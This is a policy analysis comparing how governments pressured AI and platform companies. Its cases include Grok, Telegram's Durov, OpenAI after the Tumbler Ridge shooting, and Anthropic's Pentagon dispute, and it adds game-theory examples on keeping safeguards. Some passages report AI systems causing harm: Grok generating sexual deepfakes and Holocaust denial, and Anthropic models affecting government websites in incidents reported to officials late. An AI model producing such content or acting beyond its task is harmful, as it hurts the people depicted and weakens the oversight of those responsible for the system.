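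Ofcom can start the court process for blocking a site only while a breach continues. A company can therefore escape an order by geoblocking British users and then easily restore the service, as Ofcom's head of online safety told a House of Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026). This gives companies a reason to fix a breach quickly but less reason to keep the fix in place. Griffiths suggested a new power to make companies act immediately in urgent cases.

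New general rules may do more than the investigation has to make X keep the changes it has made. In September, Ofcom (2026) told technology firms that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect at the start of December.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another law. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, yet none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. In one of them, X called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle wants the Commission to rule that a platform cannot leave a built-in chatbot out of its reports. Such a ruling would be useful because it would apply to risks that nobody has thought to ban. But the Commission had not decided the case after ten months, and a ban on a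 specific kind of tool lets officials act without first settling whether Grok counts as part of X.

### The French summons and Washington's objection

French authorities summoned Musk personally. The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit had been investigating X since January 2025, at first over claims that its algorithms were biased. It later widened the investigation to Grok's posts denying the Holocaust, which is a crime in France, and then to the sexual deepfakes. Police searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026 with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

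Prosecutors summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to "voluntary interviews" on 20 April, but neither came. On 7 May investigating judges took over the case, and prosecutors asked them to put both executives and three of Musk's companies under formal investigation. If the executives ignore a summons to be put under formal investigation, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Johanna Brousse, the head of the cybercrime unit, repeated the demand in a book that autumn, according to Noude's *Elon Musk* (2026).

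The US Justice Department refused to help the French authorities. In a letter to them that the Wall Street Journal obtained, the department objected to a "politically charged criminal proceeding" and accused France of using prosecution to regulate a social media business. The Paris prosecutor's office told Reuters that it did not know of the letter and that the French constitution guarantees judicial independence (CP24, 2026).

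The American complaint has some basis. Prosecutors themselves said, as a regulator would, that the "ultimate objective" was to make X comply with French law (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"*). An inquiry into whether an algorithm favours one political side also comes close to speech that the First Amendment protects. The complaint is much weaker on Grok's images. American law does not protect sexual abuse images of real children either, and in 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without consent.

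Prosecutors also told American authorities in March that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing. They have not published evidence for this, and a safety team of two or three people would explain what happened just as well.

The French case did not clearly lead to any restriction on Grok. X had announced its main restriction almost three weeks before the search, and Musk has been able to ignore the summons by staying out of France.

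### Durov's arrest

Pavel Durov could not avoid the French police, who were waiting when his private jet landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Uren (2026) writes in *Musk Snubs French Authorities* that Telegram had been "notoriously reluctant" to cooperate with police and child safety groups, and that large criminal markets operated on it.

After four days a judge put Durov under formal investigation. In France this means that a judge sees enough evidence to continue, and it does not imply guilt or always lead to a trial. The suspected offences included:

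- complicity in running a platform that allows illegal transactions, child abuse images, drug trafficking and fraud;
- refusing to give information to the authorities;
- money laundering;
- providing cryptographic services to criminals.

The judge released Durov on bail of €5 million, made him report to a police station twice a week and barred him from leaving France, according to Cyprus Mail (2024). Four months earlier, Durov had told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, "My number one priority in life is my freedom," as Fortune (2024) reported.

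### What Telegram changed

Under its earlier privacy policy, Telegram might disclose a user's IP address and phone number if a court order confirmed that the person was a terrorism suspect. On 23 September 2024, a month after his arrest, Durov announced that Telegram would now disclose this information about anyone who broke its rules, in response to valid legal requests. That December, after refusing for years, Telegram joined a scheme run by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps platforms detect known child abuse images.

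By its own count, Telegram answered 14 American requests for user data in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 in the whole year, so it answered about 886 in the last three months. eNCA describes a similar jump across other countries in the second half of the year. In July 2025, sources who worked on organised crime cases told AFP that French authorities had seen better cooperation since the arrest, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov questioned in France over alleged illegal content on app* (2025).

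Durov explained the figures differently. He said in October 2024 that Telegram had been able to give such data to most countries since 2018, and that European requests had risen because more officials were sending them to the right address. This may explain part of the European rise, since police forces would have learned where to write from the publicity around his arrest. It does not explain the American figures or Telegram's change of mind about the child safety scheme.

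Durov may also have had commercial motives. Telegram had announced its first annual profit, but he told investigators that it also had $2 billion of debt, and lenders dislike a company that might lose access to Europe. But Telegram had resisted for years and then reversed two policies within four months of Durov's arrest, so the arrest is by far the most likely reason.

The charge of withholding information was probably the easiest for Telegram to answer, because it only had to start replying. Removing crime from a service with hundreds of millions of users is much harder, and Durov admitted to investigators in December 2024 that the criminal presence on Telegram was growing.

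The new policy puts users at risk, because once a company has staff and rules for handing over data, every government can send requests, including those that treat dissent as a crime. Many people chose Telegram because Durov had refused Russian demands for users' data.

France eased Durov's travel ban in July 2025, allowing him to spend up to two weeks at a time in the United Arab Emirates, and lifted it that November, but the case has continued. A year after his arrest, Durov wrote that investigators were "struggling" to find wrongdoing, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Telegram’s Durov blasts French probe a year after arrest* (2025). Vedomosti's *Дурова в четвертый раз допросили в Париже по делу 2024 года* (2026) reported that they questioned him for a fourth time in July 2026. Because the legal threat has never fully ended, it is unclear whether Telegram would keep cooperating without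 it.

### Why Telegram's case bears on AI labs

Telegram is the clearest example of how a company responds when its founder may go to prison, though it does not build frontier models. France wanted Telegram to change its behavior, and the company did so, whereas Beijing barred Manus's founders from leaving China in a dispute over a sale.

Durov was personally at risk, and because he owned Telegram and set its policies, he could order the change himself. Most lab leaders have less control. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman answer to boards, and a board might keep a policy even if dropping it would protect the chief executive, or might replace the executive. Musk is the lab leader most like Durov, since he controls xAI and often makes its decisions in public.

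But the two men were in very different legal positions. Durov is a French and Russian citizen, while Musk is American and, as Uren notes, has the US government's support. Musk also had Durov's arrest as a warning. He had supported Durov in 2024 with the hashtag #FreePavel, according to Fortune (2024), and Uren writes that Musk's lawyers should keep him from travelling to Paris. An arrest may therefore work best the first time, before other executives learn to avoid the country.

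### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, before committing suicide. OpenAI's misuse scanners had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to alert the police.

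OpenAI said that the account had not met its threshold for a police report, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, as the force confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). The day after the attack, OpenAI staff attended an already planned meeting with British Columbia officials but, according to the province, did not mention the account. They asked for an RCMP contact the next day, Seek Your Sounds reports.

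Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa, according to Global News' *OpenAI reps summoned to Ottawa to discuss concerns following Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). Seven OpenAI staff met ministers on Tuesday 24 February. The ministers called the meeting "disappointing". Two days later OpenAI sent Solomon a letter with several promises:

- it would refer more cases to the police, even when a user had not spelled out a target, a method and a time;
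- it would set up direct contacts with Canadian police;
- it would work with Canadian officials and experts on its criteria for referrals;
- it would get better at catching banned users who came back.

OpenAI made the last promise because the shooter had evaded the ban by opening a second account, which the company found only after the attack. OpenAI also wrote in the letter that, under its new rules, it would report the first account to the police if it found that account today.

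OpenAI wrote that it was setting up the police contacts at "the request of the Ministers", so that change clearly came from the government. The looser criteria are harder to attribute. In its letter, OpenAI described them as already in force two days after the meeting, and it may have started revising them when it learned who the shooter was. News coverage alone might have prompted the revision. But ministers got a written account of the changes, with a public admission that the old rule had failed, probably sooner than reporters would have.

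### The privacy objection

OpenAI had defended its old threshold by arguing that too many referrals would also do harm, because it is distressing when police turn up at someone's home without good reason. OpenAI had an interest in saying so, since a strict threshold also saved it work and bad publicity. The objection is still serious, because would-be killers are extremely rare among the users of a popular chatbot.

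An example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 20 are planning an attack.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attacks the company reports | 6 | 18 |
| Harmless people it reports | 20 | 500 |
| Share of reports that are real | about 1 in 4 | about 1 in 29 |

Under the looser rule, the police receive reports on 12 more attackers and 480 more harmless people, most of whom were writing fiction, venting or unwell. Many voters would accept that tradeoff if an officer only made a phone call or checked existing records, but they might not if armed police came to the door. So the right threshold depends on what the police do with a report, which OpenAI does not control.

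The police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have led them to act, or they might have only added it to their existing file, so nobody can say that it would have prevented the attack.

Referrals may also change what people tell a chatbot. Someone with violent thoughts may stop writing about them for fear of a police visit, and then the chatbot couldn't urge that person to get help, as it otherwise might have. OpenAI could test some of this by publishing how many people it refers and how many referrals were justified. It promised Canada more transparency about its reports to police, but it could meet that promise without publishing figures that specific.

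### Speed, cost and durability

| | xAI | Telegram | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main lever | Investigations and national blocks | Arrest of the founder | Ministers' summons |
| Time to the main change | 12 days from the first official acts | 30 days from the arrest | 2 days from the meeting |
| Cost to the company | A feature that drew attention and some subscribers | Part of its reputation for secrecy | More reviewing, and some users' trust |
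| What holds the change in place | National laws, and investigations still open | An open criminal case | Its own policy and a public letter |

OpenAI faced the mildest pressure and responded fastest. The request required little of it, it could no longer defend its old rule in public, and it wanted good relations with a friendly government. Telegram had to give up part of what made it attractive, and it took an arrest to make it do so.

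OpenAI's change looks the easiest to reverse, since the company can rewrite its policy without asking anyone. But doing so would be a large risk, because ministers would renew their pressure if another attacker turned out to have had a flagged account. X could loosen its restrictions more quietly, since hardly anyone outside the company would notice if the private assistant became more permissive, unless regulators kept testing it. Ofcom planned to do this in February and March, with its own accounts and devices.

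### Visible harms and simple remedies

Pressure worked on all three companies partly because people could see what had gone wrong without technical expertise. A minister could look at a picture, or read that a company had banned a killer's account without telling anyone. The remedies were also easy to describe: turning the feature off, answering the police, and reporting more people. Officials could check much of the result by typing a prompt into Grok or counting Telegram's replies to police.

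Almost no one publicly defended these harms, either. Musk complained of political persecution, and Durov argued that a platform's founder should not be held responsible for criminals he had never met, but neither argued that the harm was acceptable. It is much harder to agree on how many harmless requests a filter should block to stop one hacker, and a company can contest that for months.

The same features explain where the pressure fell short. X fixed the public account, where officials and reporters were looking, long before it fixed the private tools. Telegram found it easier to answer letters from the police than to rid its service of crime. OpenAI lowered its threshold for reports, but it had missed the second account because of a technical failure, which a new policy could not fix by itself.

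All of this came after people had been hurt. A rule requiring xAI to examine its image tool before launch could have prevented most of the harm, and British and European law already contain such rules. Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, and the Commission is investigating whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. Both cases remained undecided in the autumn of 2026, long after X had dealt with the publicly visible pictures.

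## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In most of these cases, companies did at least part of what officials asked. Whether that made anything safer depended on the request. For companies that do not build frontier models, the table's safety column gives the closest equivalent, such as sounder lending at Ant. The last column is a judgement of how likely the pressure is to have caused the change. The table omits California's 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI because no court has ruled on it.

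| Case | Demand | Lever | Type | Safety measures | Durability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group, 2020 (China) | More of its own money in loans | Halted listing, interviews, fines | Both | Up | Lasting, in general rules | Medium |
| Chatbot registration, from 2023 (China) | Tests of answers before launch | Permission to launch | Formal | Up, mostly on content | Lasting | Medium |
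| Travel limits, from 2025 (China) | Ask before going abroad | Approvals, held passports | Mostly informal | Mixed | Still in force | Low |
| Manus, 2026 (China) | Undo the sale to Meta | Exit ban, blocked deal | Both | None | Lasting so far | High |
| Facebook and Covid-19, 2021 (US) | Restrict more posts | Private and public complaints | Informal | Mixed | Dropped later | High |
| Meta's reversal, 2025 (US) | Restrict fewer posts | Threats | Informal | Mixed | Lasting so far | Low |
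| Chatbots' politics, 2025 (US) | Neutral answers | Letters, purchasing rules | Both | Mixed | Lasting so far | Low |
| OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 (California, Delaware) | Nonprofit control, safety terms | Power to go to court | Formal | Up | Binding terms | High |
| Pentagon dispute, 2026 (US) | Drop two limits on use | Supply-chain-risk designation | Formal | Kept at Anthropic, down at rivals | Still in court | Medium |
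| Export order, 2026 (US) | Stronger safeguard | Is-informed letter | Formal | Up slightly | Lasting so far | High |
| GPT-5.6, 2026 (US) | Limited release | Request | Informal | Up | Meant to be short | High |
| British testers, 2026 (US) | Make AISI wait | Private request | Informal | Down | Reportedly reversed | Medium |
| Cryptography, 2026 (US) | Pause research | Private request | Informal | Mixed | Reportedly still paused | Medium |
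| White House pledges, 2023 (US) | Testing, security, reporting | Hint of regulation | Informal | Up by an unknown amount | Partly kept | Low |
| White House accord, 2026 (US) | Controls and audits | Presidential invitation | Informal | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Low |
| Grok, 2026 (several countries) | Stop undressing people | Investigations, blocks | Formal | Up | Partial | High |
| Telegram, 2024 (France) | Answer the police | Founder's arrest | Formal | Up | Lasting so far | High |
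| OpenAI and Tumbler Ridge, 2026 (Canada) | Report more threats | Ministers' summons | Informal | Up | Company policy only | Medium |

Safety measures increased in nine cases, each time after officials had asked for something similar. They decreased in two cases, once after the Pentagon asked for fewer limits and once after the White House asked labs to make British testers wait. No lab clearly became less careful in response to a government pushing for more care. The closest case is the cryptography pause, which may have reduced testing.

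In five of the seven high-confidence cases, the government used a legal act. Legal acts may be so common in this group only because orders leave better records. The two informal cases are clear for unusual reasons: a congressional committee published Facebook's emails, and OpenAI itself said that the government had asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

Changes lasted best when they became general rules or signed terms. The June settlement with Anthropic is less secure because Commerce can bring the controls back. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called it a "fragile truce".

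### When a company gives in

A simple calculation explains much of this. A company gives in when the chance of punishment, multiplied by the cost of the punishment, is greater than the cost of giving in. Suppose giving in would cost a lab $0.8 billion and punishment would cost it $5 billion. These numbers, and those in the worked examples below, are invented.

| Situation | Chance of punishment | Expected cost of refusing | What the lab does |
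|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.3 | $1.5 billion | Gives in |
| Courts may block the punishment | 0.1 | $0.5 billion | Refuses |
| Courts may block it, but a rival is ready to take the lab's place | 0.2 | $1 billion | Gives in |

The lab gives in when it puts the chance of punishment above 16%, because 16% of the $5 billion it would lose is $0.8 billion, which is what giving in costs. A modest change in what executives expect from a judge or a competitor can therefore reverse the decision. Cheap demands succeed easily because a smaller chance of punishment is enough. If giving in cost only $50 million, the lab would do so at any chance above 1%.

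A rival makes punishment more likely because officials lose less by punishing a supplier they can replace. xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms by the day before Hegseth met Amodei. But having a replacement also gives officials the milder option of dropping the supplier. Judge Lin wrote in March that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

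The calculation assumes that giving in ends the danger. Suppose the lab expects a 20% chance of the same punishment even if it gives in, because officials distrust it or will soon ask for more. Giving in would then cost $0.8 billion plus 20% of $5 billion, or $1.8 billion. Refusing would cost $1.5 billion, so the lab refuses. Officials who punish a lab that has cooperated make their next threat less effective. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5 before its release, but still had only hours to respond in June.

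The calculation predicts whether a lab will comply with a state's demand, but not whether complying will make its models safer. Under the same threat, a lab would add a filter or remove one, depending on what the state demanded, provided that both changes cost the same.

### What the calculation leaves out

Grossi (2026) argues in *Expressive Governance Is a First Amendment Threat Hiding in Plain Sight* that when the government punishes a company for refusing its demands, every company that depends on federal contracts or approvals learns from it. The essay points to similar treatment of law firms, universities and media organisations. Grossi filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and the essay names no AI lab that dropped a safeguard out of fear. Anticipatory compliance is hard to document, so the lack of an example is weak evidence either way.

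Grossi proposes that courts shift the burden of proof. Once a company shows a suspicious pattern and its dependence on the government, officials would have to prove that they would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. That would reduce the chance of punishment for every lab, including those that never sue.

American officials also want AI executives to talk less. Lawmakers and White House advisers told Axios that lab leaders had become a political liability, partly because they promise prosperity and warn of catastrophe in the same appearance (Curi, 2026, *Washington's message to AI execs*). In October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, complained to Amodei about his "panic-inducing commentary". Curi also reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has a developing investigation of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Nothing links the investigation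 to the complaints, but executives might still consider it when deciding whether to speak publicly.

If executives stopped issuing warnings, the public would lose information, though some of it is self-interested. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules (PBS News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The same motive could explain some safety measures that look like responses to pressure. A lab may adopt a test because it hopes that test, rather than a stricter one, will become the standard.

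Silence about flaws would be worse. Amodei attended the White House lunch in September without mentioning safety incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies after finishing its reviews. The administration was still developing its incident-reporting process, which the labs found confusing. Criticism for reporting late may lead a lab to report sooner next time, but an order like the one in June gives it a reason to stay silent.

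Rivalry between countries makes restraint harder. A lab that delays a model falls behind competitors, and an official who demands the delay can expect to be told that China will win. In its advice to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) says the case for dropping safety rules to win the race depends on three assumptions: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

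Abiri's evidence is strongest on the first assumption. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so a country could give up lasting protections for a brief advantage. The evidence on innovation is weaker for AI because, as Abiri notes, much of the research concerns environmental rules. Even a short lead can matter a great deal if a lab uses its best model to build the next one. Arel (2026) hopes that a careful lab would use a lead of a few months to slow down and do safety work, but calls the forum post making this point, *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, low-confidence.

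Some leaders refuse on principle, which the calculation can include as an extra cost of giving in. If keeping its two limits were worth $1 billion to a lab, giving in would cost $1.8 billion and refusing $1.5 billion, so the lab would refuse even without help from the courts. But anyone can explain any refusal this way afterwards, so the calculation is a fair test only if someone estimates the costs before the company decides.

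Acting on principle can also serve a company's commercial interests. The philosopher Michael Gregory points out in the Miami Herald's *From oversight to coercion* that Anthropic had marketed its commitment to safety as what set it apart from OpenAI. Anthropic could have lost customers and staff if it had publicly given up both limits.

### China and the United States

The two countries differ most clearly in their courts. Ant had few ways to contest the suspension of its listing, and DeepSeek's engineers had no published order to challenge. Anthropic won a court order 22 days after the Pentagon's designation letter.

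The difference shrinks when American officials cite national security. In September the D.C. Circuit's majority wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks, Stanciuc reported. According to CCIA, the majority read the 2018 law as requiring no bad intent, so "manipulate" could simply mean to control skilfully. Judge Henderson objected that a contractor would then count as a risk just for being willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon considered unreasonable.

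Secrecy is a less clear difference between the two countries. Chinese regulators published their demands on Ant, while the White House made its request about British testers privately. Reporters learned of that request, and of China's travel approvals, from anonymous sources. The countries differ more in how openly people challenge the government once a story is out. Members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the June order, and Amodei and Altman both criticised the government's methods. No head of a Chinese lab has publicly criticised the travel rules.

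China restricts the movement of people who build AI, while the United States has mostly restricted the technology. There are no reports of Washington stopping an American AI researcher from leaving the country. In either country, moving the company abroad does little to avoid the restrictions. Manus moved to Singapore, and Beijing still undid its sale. An American lab would have to take its models abroad, and the Commerce Department has already treated foreigners' use of a model as an export.

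The personal risk is greater in China, where officials stopped Manus's founders from leaving the country to go home. No American official has detained the head of a frontier lab, although Trump threatened Zuckerberg with prison and Anthropic with criminal consequences. Democracies also arrest founders, as France did with Durov, though he knew what the judges suspected him of.

### The case for state leverage

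The best argument for state leverage is that a lab cannot stay careful for long if its competitors do not. Suppose two labs, A and B, must each decide whether to keep an expensive safeguard. The table shows each lab's gain, with Lab A's first.

| | Lab B keeps it | Lab B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps it | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab gains 1 more by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other lab does. So both drop it and gain 2 each, although they would both prefer to keep it and gain 3 each. Suppose the government fines any lab 1.5 for dropping the safeguard. Dropping it then brings 2.5 instead of 4 if the other lab keeps it, and 0.5 instead of 2 if the other lab drops it. Keeping it brings 3 and 1 in those cases, so both labs do better by keeping it.

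Anthropic weakened its safety policy in February, partly because of its rivals, which is good evidence that competition can lead a lab to weaken its safeguards. In June Anthropic also asked for rules that bind every lab. A company may want such rules partly because it expects to influence them, but a lab that cannot keep a safeguard unless its rivals do would want them too.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) applies the same reasoning to countries. A country that slows down alone may fall behind, so lasting restraint needs international verification. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also warns that governments could lose all ability to restrain AI. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few, so it is much easier to stop someone from training a dangerous model than to stop everyone from using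 it.

Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates Barnett cites. If the training time stays the same, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years at the slow rate and fewer than 30 at the fast one. If a government waits until it is sure of the danger, the training may no longer require a large data centre.

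Barnett's plan would put AI chips in monitored data centres and ban training runs above a set size. None of the governments in the comparison has used that kind of leverage. They pressure companies and their leaders, which can produce a new filter in two weeks but does little to track chips.

### The case against it

A government can also use its leverage to remove safeguards. In the two-lab example, suppose it penalizes each lab 1.5 for keeping the safeguard. Each lab then gains 2.5 by dropping it, up from 1. If both keep it, each gets only 1.5, less than the 2 each would get if both dropped it. A binding agreement to keep the safeguard would no longer help, because neither lab would want to sign it.

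Gregory thinks this is what happened in the Pentagon dispute. Labs that give up safeguards for fear of losing contracts are in a trap, and Gregory says "it's being maintained by the government through incentives". Gregory also argues that officials are redefining safety to mean that the state can control a system, when it used to mean protecting the public. This argument fits the Pentagon's demand better than it fits the export order, in which the same administration insisted on a stronger safeguard.

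Uneven pressure also causes the lab under pressure to lose business to the one officials leave alone. If the government fines only Lab A for dropping the safeguard, Lab A keeps it and gains 1, while Lab B drops it and gains 4. Arel makes a similar complaint about the June order, which cut many Anthropic researchers off from a model that was speeding up their work, while competitors carried on. Estimates of that speed-up ranged from about 1.5 to 4 times. But Anthropic probably lost little time, because its researchers could use an older model in the meantime and its foreign staff got access back after two weeks.

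Clear laws could reduce both dangers. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, wants Congress to set transparent, predictable and fair rules for testing and approving frontier models. Such rules would make it harder for officials to single out one lab or suddenly change their demands. But a law can still set the wrong requirements. China's chatbot standard, for example, is public and general but does not cover help with biological weapons.

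### Hidden cases and small numbers

Eighteen cases can suggest a pattern but cannot prove what caused it. Rost (2026) gives the same warning about a smaller sample in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which compares six ways of governing AI using the same questions. Rost could not tell whether oversight of the most capable systems was weak because they were so capable or because the rules for them were voluntary. Similarly, governments often used legal acts when they wanted something expensive or urgent, so the effect of the legal act is hard to separate from the effect of the demand.

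Rost also notes that another analyst could reasonably rate borderline cases differently. The same is true here, especially of the "medium" ratings. For example, someone who trusts Reuters' anonymous sources would have high confidence that the NSA caused the cryptography pause.

The cases are also not independent of each other. Anthropic was involved in at least six of them, and seven took place under the second Trump administration, so part of the pattern may reflect one company and one group of officials. Most of the AI cases are less than a year old, so a change described as having lasted "so far" has often lasted only a few months.

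Cases that stay secret could distort the picture even more. Suppose officials make 100 private requests, and labs agree to 90 and refuse 10. If nine of the agreements and eight of the refusals leak, the public would conclude that labs comply about half the time, when they comply 90% of the time. The distortion could also go the other way, because when a lab politely ignores a request, neither the lab nor the official who made it has much reason to tell anyone.
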